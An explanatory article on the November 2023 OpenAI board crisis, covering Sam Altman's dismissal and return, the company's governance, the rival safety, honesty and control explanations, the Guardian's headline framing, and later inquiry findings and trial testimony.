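# The Guardian's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

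## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Five days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him gave up their seats. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour without saying what about, so reporters looked for the reasons themselves. One early account described a conflict between AI safety and profit. The British daily The Guardian was among the papers that covered the story. Statements here about its coverage are based on headlines, bylines and other publications' pages, not the text of its articles.

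### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of Silicon Valley investors founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. They wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The founders pledged a total of $1bn, but OpenAI estimates that only about $130m of it arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Computing power and good researchers cost much more than that.

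OpenAI's remedy, in 2019, was to create a commercial arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return, but only up to a fixed limit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $1m could take out at most $100m, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. All investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's mission came before their own financial stake. The charity's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

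Microsoft became the largest backer on these terms. According to The Fletcher School, it started with $1bn and had invested more than $13bn by 2024, without a seat on the non-profit board. During the crisis, Confino (2023) wrote that Microsoft was paying billions and still could not tell OpenAI what to do. Microsoft did have another kind of leverage, because OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres. Jeremy Kahn had described this dependence in Fortune (2023) as close to handing over control, whatever the governance documents said.

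Those documents made it easy for a majority of directors to remove a colleague without warning. The charity's bylaws of January 2016, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), also make the directors the charity's only "members". Members can remove any director "with or without cause", without a meeting or prior notice, if as many of them consent in writing as would be needed to win a vote at a meeting. When the same people act as a board, a special meeting normally requires at least 48 hours' notice, and a decision without a meeting requires everyone's consent. A majority could therefore act first as members to remove a colleague from the board, then act as a board, by now unanimous, to dismiss that person from any executive post. This holds for 2023 only if the bylaws had not been amended by then, but The Economist relied on the same bylaws when it explained the firing.

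By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members from eight in 2019, so a majority took four votes instead of five. Three members were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

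### From Friday to Wednesday

The most exact record of the firing is a timeline that Brockman, who was on the losing side, posted that evening. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed it in full. Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night, asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was out and that the news would follow very soon. At 12.19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and four minutes later he sent him a link to a separate call, where Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before, and the rest of the management found out afterwards.

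In a public announcement published at about the same time, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process", in which the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI said this had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities, and that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". This candour statement was the only reason OpenAI gave the public, and it named no incident and no subject on which Altman had misled anyone. The announcement also recalled OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity and called new leadership necessary, but it did not connect the mission to anything Altman had done.

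Murati immediately became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers had reportedly left by the evening, according to Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023).

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that Altman had not been fired for malfeasance. By then Altman and Brockman were pitching a new start-up to investors, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2023). OpenAI's existing investors wanted Altman back, and *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) noted that the directors might lose their seats if he returned. On Sunday Altman was back at headquarters, where he posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass. That afternoon, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that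 the talks were stuck on his role and who would sit on the board. Late that night the board turned him down and made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, its second interim chief executive in three days.

Shear began on Monday by criticising the board that had just hired him. He wrote that it had handled the removal and its communications "very badly", and he promised to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days. The Associated Press reported his remarks in *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. By then nearly the whole staff was in revolt, and Sutskever had changed sides. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote, expressing regret for his part in the board's action. He also signed a letter calling for every director, including himself, to resign. Employees had been pressing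 him to switch all weekend, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report with additions from Bloomberg.

That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. On Monday night they were still holding out and were ready to see whether employees really would leave. Outside pressure was building. Venture investors were looking into legal action, early backer Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit, and the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined him. Late that evening Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning. Fortune (2023) reported that early on Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, with a new board of three.

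### The staff letter

In a letter that circulated on Monday 20 November, the signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, which had assured them that there was a job for everyone. They said they would "take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated and two new lead independent directors appointed, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". The passage is in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board.

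The letter also said that after the firing, the remaining executives had urged the board to step down in favour of directors who could stabilise the company. It alleged that the board had refused and told them that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The signatories wanted the directors gone, and none of the four directors answered the Associated Press's calls. The alleged statement is less absurd than it sounds as a reading of the charity's purpose, since the mission was about the effects of AGI and did not depend on the company's survival. To employees, it must have sounded like a threat to their work.

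The reported number of signatories depends on when they were counted. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* gave nearly 500 out of a staff of more than 700, and the journalist Kara Swisher posted 505 out of 700. By Monday afternoon, Bloomberg's count was over 700 out of about 770, which Engadget added to its story as an update. A later story can still give an older count. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave at least 725 on Tuesday, but The Irish Times cited people with direct knowledge who put the total at 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday. Later accounts often say 745.

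The reported size of the workforce also changed. Swisher's figure of 505 signatures is 72% of 700 employees but 66% of 770. The final number of signatures is about 97% of the workforce on any of the late counts. The Associated Press had a copy of the letter and could see that the names came to a majority of the staff, but it could not confirm that all of them belonged to employees. Most other reports left out this caveat. Reports also give different numbers of directors. The Associated Press correctly described a letter to a board of four, and The Irish Times correctly wrote that three directors were refusing to resign, because Sutskever had by then signed.

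Signing the letter was easier than resigning, particularly with a job waiting at Microsoft. It remains unknown whether 700 people would have quit, because the board settled before anyone had to. The directors still could not safely ignore the threat, because they could not run OpenAI without its staff, even though they had the legal power to run it without Altman.

### Microsoft's part

Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. GeekWire independently confirmed that the company heard only shortly before the announcement. The Economist reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard a few minutes before Altman himself, which is hard to reconcile with the other two reports. Nadella has since testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal, according to Courthouse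 News. In all of these accounts, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no chance to object.

Nadella first said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI. Privately, by Saturday 18 November, he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to California Insider's account of documents from the same lawsuit. He said in court that he had not wanted the group to set up on its own or recruiters to lure away the employees.

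Over the weekend, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital worked to bring Altman back. Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed. McCauley testified that Nadella had seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, but Nadella denied making demands, as People Matters reported. On the Monday he took a milder position in public, saying he would not oppose Altman's reinstatement and would back him at either OpenAI or Microsoft.

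Within hours of Shear's appointment, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Robison (2023) reported the news in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* at 3.46 a.m. on Monday in New York, or 12.46 a.m. in San Francisco, which is probably why some accounts date the job offer to Sunday and others to Monday. Microsoft extended the offer to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. This made the staff letter's threat of resignations credible, and it protected Microsoft whether or not Altman returned to OpenAI. Microsoft's shares rose 2% on Monday to a record high.

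Nadella also had a say in who might replace the directors. According to GeekWire's report on his testimony, he objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the games executive Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and the board was free to ignore them. When OpenAI completed the settlement on 29 November, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) treated the seat as part of the same deal. An observer could not block a dismissal, but would probably give Microsoft more warning than the minute it had before Altman's firing was announced.

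### Who left, who stayed and who joined

Of the four directors who had removed Altman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on a three-member interim board. Murati went back to her post as chief technology officer, and Brockman returned to help run the company.

The staff got only part of what they had asked for in their letter. They had demanded that all the directors leave, but one remained, and only one of the two replacements they had suggested, Taylor, got a seat. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and he accepted an inquiry into the events that had led to his removal. Taylor and Summers, who had taken no part in the firing, oversaw the inquiry, and by 8 December they had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale to carry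 it out. The researchers who had resigned in the first hours came back, and Altman wrote in a message to employees, which OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee and that he bore Sutskever no ill will.

OpenAI has since replaced the structure that made the crisis possible. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the new arrangement, announced in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a more conventional company without capped returns, in which Microsoft initially held roughly 27%. Altman again has a seat on the charity's board, alongside Taylor and D'Angelo. Dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the charity's board, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). That article, in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, drew on expert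 evidence in Musk's lawsuit. The Foundation can still replace the non-employee directors at any time.

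## Safety, honesty or control: the explanations offered at the time

The board named no incident in its candour statement, so reporters and commentators had to infer the cause of the firing from leaks and OpenAI's history. Their main explanations were that the directors feared Altman was rushing products to market, that they no longer believed what he told them, and that the two sides were fighting over control of the company. These explanations can overlap, and a quarrel that autumn over a research paper lends some support to all three.

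### Fear of commercial haste

OpenAI had a non-profit board so that someone could stop a chief executive who moved too fast. Altman himself had promoted it that way. On his world tour in 2023 he portrayed the structure as a firebreak against irresponsible development, according to Wired's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. A commentary in Fortune (2023) argued that directors have cause to act if they feel the chief executive is not fulfilling the mission. It also recalled an interview, days before the firing, in which Altman called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless term". That remark touched on the directors' own job. Company documents made them responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, as Will Dunn explained in the New Statesman (2023). (Dunn took this to mean deciding when the machine is sentient, but the definition he quoted is about outperforming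 people at economically valuable work and does not mention consciousness.)

Several news organisations found sources who described such a conflict. Allyn (2023), in *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, cited sources close to the discussions who said Altman had been at odds with board members over hasty commercialisation. The directors wondered whether he took the risks seriously enough or mainly wanted to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors. Former employees made a similar complaint in an anonymous letter during the crisis, urging the board not to "succumb to the pressures of profit-driven interests". Allyn's sources described the worry in general terms and did not mention a particular launch that the directors had tried to stop. Allyn also credited Altman with taking a middle course, with OpenAI releasing new tools to small groups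 before larger ones.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic gave the most detailed version, calling the firing the culmination of a power struggle between techno-optimists, who wanted rapid commercialisation, and people who feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adopted this account and added a New York Times report that Sutskever had grown alarmed about the technology's risks and how seriously Altman took them. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Willison, 2023), a short note by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison on the Atlantic article of that name, said the article "strongly supports" the theory of a split between speed to market and cautious research.

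On 22 November, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Its anonymous sources said Q* could do basic mathematics without outside help, which some observers took as a sign of logical reasoning and so a step towards AGI. If the report was right, the directors had a specific danger in mind, not just a general unease. But according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), other sources soon disputed both the size of the advance and its connection with Altman's firing.

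Shear contradicted the safety explanation on his first day as interim chief executive. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the directors' support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He had previously spoken about slowing AI development, so he had no obvious reason to play down a safety motive. But he had been in the post for only hours, needed to calm employees and customers, and had just promised an investigation into what had happened. His statement is stronger evidence against a dispute over Q*, or any other single safety issue, than against a general loss of confidence in how Altman handled risk, the broader worry that Allyn's sources described.

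### The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner's research centre, CSET, published *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief she had co-written on how policymakers can credibly reveal and assess intentions in AI. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Toner and her co-authors criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have set off. They praised Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude. Holding back a product costs a company money, so it is better evidence of good intentions than a promise.

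Altman reprimanded Toner in an email that The New York Times obtained. He wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach, according to Futurism. The objection had some basis, because a regulator could quote a director's published criticism against the company. A person familiar with the exchange told Bloomberg that Toner had informed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer their questions. The Star ran the Bloomberg story as *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023).

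Altman then tried to get Toner off the board, weeks before his own dismissal. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* summarised the Times report on the attempt. Toner and Sutskever reportedly saw it as evidence that he did not have OpenAI's best interests at heart. Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker, citing a source familiar with the events, reported that Altman had played directors against one another to force her out.

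The dispute is at least as good evidence of distrust, or of a struggle over board seats, as it is of fear about commercial haste. Toner had written about safety, but Altman's reported objection concerned a regulator, and directors seem to have turned against him because he tried to remove a colleague and because of how he went about it.

### Distrust of Altman's word

Distrust is the only explanation the directors themselves gave the public, and it does not depend on a dispute about safety. The three outside directors relied on OpenAI's executives for much of what they knew about the company, so if they could not believe the chief executive, they could not supervise him on safety, money or anything else. A commentator in UnHerd (2023) suggested that the board's phrase "not consistently candid" was a way of accusing Altman of lying.

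The honesty explanation also fits facts that the safety explanation does not. Lightcap could truthfully tell employees that Altman had committed no malfeasance, and Shear could truthfully deny a specific safety dispute, without contradicting the board. Duhigg's account suggests what the directors might have meant, since a chief executive who plays directors against one another is probably not being candid with all of them.

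The weakness of the charge against Altman in November 2023 was that the directors published no examples. Without them, Altman could not answer it, employees could not judge it, and people who already trusted him had no reason to stop. Duhigg's source was anonymous, and former directors described specific incidents in public only later, some of them under oath.

### A fight for control

*Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison's summary of a New York Times report with the same headline, describes a board that had been quarrelling for over a year, including about who should fill its empty seats. He thought the report was the first to offer even a glimmer of an explanation.

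The empty seats mattered because the four directors who acted against Altman were the smallest possible majority. If he had replaced Toner with a supporter, his opponents would have had only three votes, too few to dismiss him. On this reading, the directors acted in November because they might soon have lost their majority.

The argument over Altman's leadership was older than ChatGPT. According to the same Times report, a senior scientist who left in 2021 to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and they left after that failed. Sutskever had a more recent grievance. In July 2023 he had formed a team to work out how to control future superintelligent systems, but in October OpenAI reduced his responsibilities, which The Star connected with friction between him, Altman and Brockman. He appealed to the board and won over some members,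 including Toner.

Other writers blamed OpenAI's structure more than anyone's ambitions. Dunn argued in the New Statesman that the structure was the "real underlying cause", because it gave the directors a power they could never really use. Allyn also traced the conflict to combining a charity's mission with a company that needed investors.

A struggle for control explains when the board fired Altman better than it explains why. The outside directors had no equity or jobs at OpenAI, so they had little to gain personally from winning. They presumably wanted control for some further purpose, which reporters described as slowing Altman down and getting honest information from him.

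### Where the Guardian's headlines stood

A news report frames a story, or conveys what it is about, through what it selects and stresses. The headline is the most visible part of that frame. Four Guardian headlines from the crisis and its aftermath stress quite different things. The wording of three comes from search listings, some of them for sites that repost articles, so it may differ slightly from what the paper first printed.

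The Guardian said in the headline of its editorial that the changes at OpenAI "deliver more for shareholders than for humanity". This is a broad version of the safety-against-commerce frame, setting the public interest against investors. It echoes OpenAI's charter, quoted in the New Statesman, under which the "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". But the headline is a judgement on the outcome rather than an explanation of Altman's dismissal, since the new arrangements could favour shareholders even if the old board had dismissed him purely for dishonesty.

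The other headlines fit less well. "What the hell happened?", the headline on a column by Nils Pratley, leaves the cause open. The headline on John Naughton's column called the firm "much more complex" than its trusted face. That shifts attention from Altman to the organisation, which would suit an explanation based on structure or control, although "complex" could mean many things.

The fourth headline, "Huge egos are in play", emphasises personalities. Search listings give Blake Montgomery as the report's author. A page at New York University's Stern School of Business lists *‘Huge egos are in play’* (2023) among its press items under Paul M. Barrett's name, dated 23 November. The quotation marks in the title suggest that the phrase came from someone Montgomery quoted, possibly Barrett, rather than from the paper itself.

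The headlines support only the modest claim that the Guardian's editorial used a safety-against-commerce frame and that the paper also published other frames. They do not show which frame dominated, because four headlines are only part of what the paper ran, and editors, who usually write headlines, may stress something that takes up little of the article. An editorial and two opinion columns also do not show how the news reporters handled the story. Only the articles could show whom the reporters quoted, how they treated the candour statement, or whether they gave Shear's denial any weight.

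*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) shows the kind of work a firmer answer would take. The researchers collected the full text of 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, including the Guardian, and used software to label the roles that AI played in some 49,000 sentences. Two people then coded samples by hand. The articles end in May 2023, before Altman's firing, but the researchers found that AI had become more closely associated with dangers and risks in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Journalists covering the firing therefore already had a familiar story about dangerous AI to fit it into.

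### What other commentators made of it

The Guardian was not alone in concluding that commercial interests had won. The harshest version was probably Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece that called OpenAI "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism". It based this on who had forced the board out and who had joined it. Yet the author also conceded that nobody knew why the directors had fired Altman, "other than that it was a conflict between the for-profit and nonprofit sides", which assumed an explanation that was itself in dispute.

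CJR concluded that people who wanted faster AI research appeared to have won, and quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought an attempt to slow AI down would end up accelerating it. But it noted that Altman had made concessions to return. In *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023), the international affairs institute Chatham House was more careful about causes. It said that outsiders could see a fight between an idealistic model and the realities of the tech sector, but allowed that personal rivalries or jeopardised share sales might have contributed. Its larger complaint was that a tiny group of companies and investors was making the decisions for everyone else. In *Firing Sam Altman has thrown the AI race back open* (2023), The Spectator Australia similarly saw control returning to the familiar technology giants.

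Some writers pointed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Many of its followers worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. A columnist in The Irish Times (2023) described OpenAI as a working example of the movement and thought the company's charity and commercial arm were bound to clash over ideology. This explanation is incomplete, because Altman had also warned publicly about existential risks.

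A commentary in The Scotsman (2023) objected to the terms of the whole debate, arguing that powerful people at AI companies wanted to direct attention to hypothetical catastrophes or future benefits when AI models were already doing harm. If that is right, a contest between safety and commerce leaves out many of the people AI affects.

### How people in the industry discussed it

Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, found some support for that objection on social media. In December 2023, they collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name, hashtag and account. For X, they used Google searches to list 101 AI-related organisations, looked for the accounts of up to three people at each, and gathered about 1,700 posts in January 2024, around 280 of which mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They mapped which hashtags appeared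 together on LinkedIn and who reposted whom on X, then read selected posts from the main clusters closely.

Three themes stood out:

- **Longtermism**, in the authors' usage, covers posts about AGI, human extinction and the need to align future machines with human values. Speculation about Q* belonged here.
- **Regulatory ambivalence** covers posts that called for AI governance but doubted that governments were competent to provide it, and often preferred that the industry govern itself.
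- **Techno-hagiography** is the authors' name for posts that treated Altman as a lone genius and his return as a hero's victory.

Stanusch and Rogers also found opposing themes on X. Some users wanted governments to regulate urgently because they did not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Others criticised racism and the dominance of white men in the industry. Stanusch and Rogers argue that the industry deflects such criticism by moving the discussion to future dangers and by presenting itself as best placed to solve the problems it admits to.

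The posts can show which subjects drew attention, but not whether anyone raised them to deflect criticism. LinkedIn users had their own reasons to praise a famous chief executive, and according to the study, many used the controversy to promote courses, companies or themselves. The X sample came from English-language searches and leaned towards chief executives and managers. LinkedIn's search ranking, which outsiders do not fully understand, also affected which posts the researchers saw. The study covers neither newspapers nor the directors' reasons, so it cannot be used to judge whether the Guardian's editorial was right. It suggests that AGI and admiration for Altman were prominent in the industry's own discussion. The themes do not include Altman's honesty with his board, the one issue the directors had publicly raised.

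## What later inquiries and testimony showed

### WilmerHale's inquiry

The inquiry that Altman agreed to when he returned ended in March 2024. Lawyers from the firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board led to his firing.

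The lawyers also concluded that the directors had not acted because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because the company was developing AI too fast. Nor had its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners, prompted the decision. NPR's sources had described roughly that concern about the pace of development in 2023, so this finding is strong evidence against the safety explanation. Shear had said something similar on his first day, but the lawyers had three months and could question the directors.

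The inquiry settled less about Altman's honesty. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement about his candour "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors had given their real reasons. The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman had actually misled them. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but also that the board had acted within its broad discretion. The two findings are compatible, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he did obliges it to.

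The lawyers criticised the directors for dismissing Altman in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving him a chance to answer. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

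OpenAI released a summary of the investigation but no full report, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. The summary came from the OpenAI committee that had commissioned the investigation, when Altman was already running the company again. The New Yorker later reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in 2025 that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself. His answers are in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record from Musk's lawsuit that a user posted on the forum LessWrong.

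After the inquiry ended, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, bringing it to seven members. The new directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI said the three had experience in technology, non-profits and board governance, but did not mention AI safety. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

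### Toner's account

In May 2024 Toner gave some of the examples missing from the board's statement about Altman's candour. She told The TED AI Show podcast that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, also disputed the Q* theory, which held that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

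A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member, we learned about ChatGPT*, reproduces her four examples:

- Altman did not tell the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the directors learned of it on Twitter. This is mainly a complaint about control, since directors cannot oversee a launch they have not heard of. Toner did not say that the release was unsafe.
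- He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. This concerns honesty about money.
- He gave the board inaccurate information, on several occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes. Here honesty and safety overlap. Even if every process was working well, the directors had no means of knowing it.
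- After her research paper appeared, he lied to other directors to push her off the board. This concerns honesty and control together.

Toner thought the press had overstated the importance of the paper. The directors were already seriously discussing dismissing Altman when the quarrel over it took place in late October 2023, so the quarrel deepened a distrust they already had.

Taylor and Summers, both current directors, answered Toner within days. She and McCauley had just published an article in The Economist, arguing from their experience at OpenAI that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers rejected the pair's claims about events at the company and called Altman "highly forthcoming". They pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a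 research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about how important the launch looked beforehand, but it doesn't address the complaints about the fund and the safety processes.

The article in The Economist comes closer than anything in Toner's list to the explanation that the firing was a conflict between safety and commerce. But its argument was about whether AI companies can regulate themselves, and Toner told the podcast that the four directors fired Altman because they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

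### The dossier

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. It contained internal messages, documents and photographs, along with allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reported that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman's job gave him responsibility for humanity's future and that he could not be trusted with it. Those directors' concerns about his honesty were therefore closely tied to their concerns about safety.

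Sutskever had already testified about the material in his October 2025 deposition. He said he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had written a similar memo about Brockman, which may explain why the page counts differ. D'Angelo had most likely asked him for the supporting screenshots. Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

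Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him, for each episode in the memo, whether he had spoken to the other people involved, and he had not. For example, he had written that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and had never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", although he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

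The part of the memo most relevant to safety has the same weakness. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on a matter involving GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB, an internal safety board. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

His evidence on control was first-hand. He agreed that he had been waiting for a time when most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and said that a series of departures from the board had created that opportunity. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. This supports the view that the directors' votes decided the timing.

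Sutskever was also less sympathetic to Toner than the 2023 reports suggested. He thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her. If the reports were right that Altman's campaign against her turned Sutskever against him, Sutskever must have objected to how Altman conducted it, since he had agreed with the aim.

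### What the witnesses told the jury

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves, and his lawyers brought up the firing to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had reason to look for people who distrusted Altman, but the witnesses spoke under oath, and several described things they had seen themselves.

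Mira Murati gave the most important testimony on safety procedure. According to Futurism, she said in recorded testimony that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode. Because she was his source, the memo and her testimony do not corroborate each other, but she could describe at first hand what Altman had told her. The alleged falsehood was about whether a safety check applied, so it fits both the honesty and the safety explanations, but it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

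Murati also said that Altman told different people opposite things, undermined her and was "creating chaos". Even so, she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She feared that the company would fall apart. Someone could evidently share much of the directors' view of Altman and still think firing him was a mistake.

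Helen Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the board's decision to remove Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she traced the decision back to Sutskever confiding in her. The reasons she gave the court were Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints about his management from two members of his inner team.

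Toner told the ChatGPT story slightly differently this time. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, reports that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In both versions, Altman had not told the directors. Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board then, testified that it had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but her testimony on this point matched a complaint Toner had made two years earlier.

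Tasha McCauley did the most to connect the three explanations. She said in a video deposition that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but that it worked only if executives kept the board informed. She said the directors had come to doubt both what Altman told them and whether they were really overseeing the commercial arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony, including her description of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. On this account, the directors cared about safety but fired Altman because they could not supervise him, which is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

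On the same day, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk. One of Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his answer is not evidence that the episode happened.

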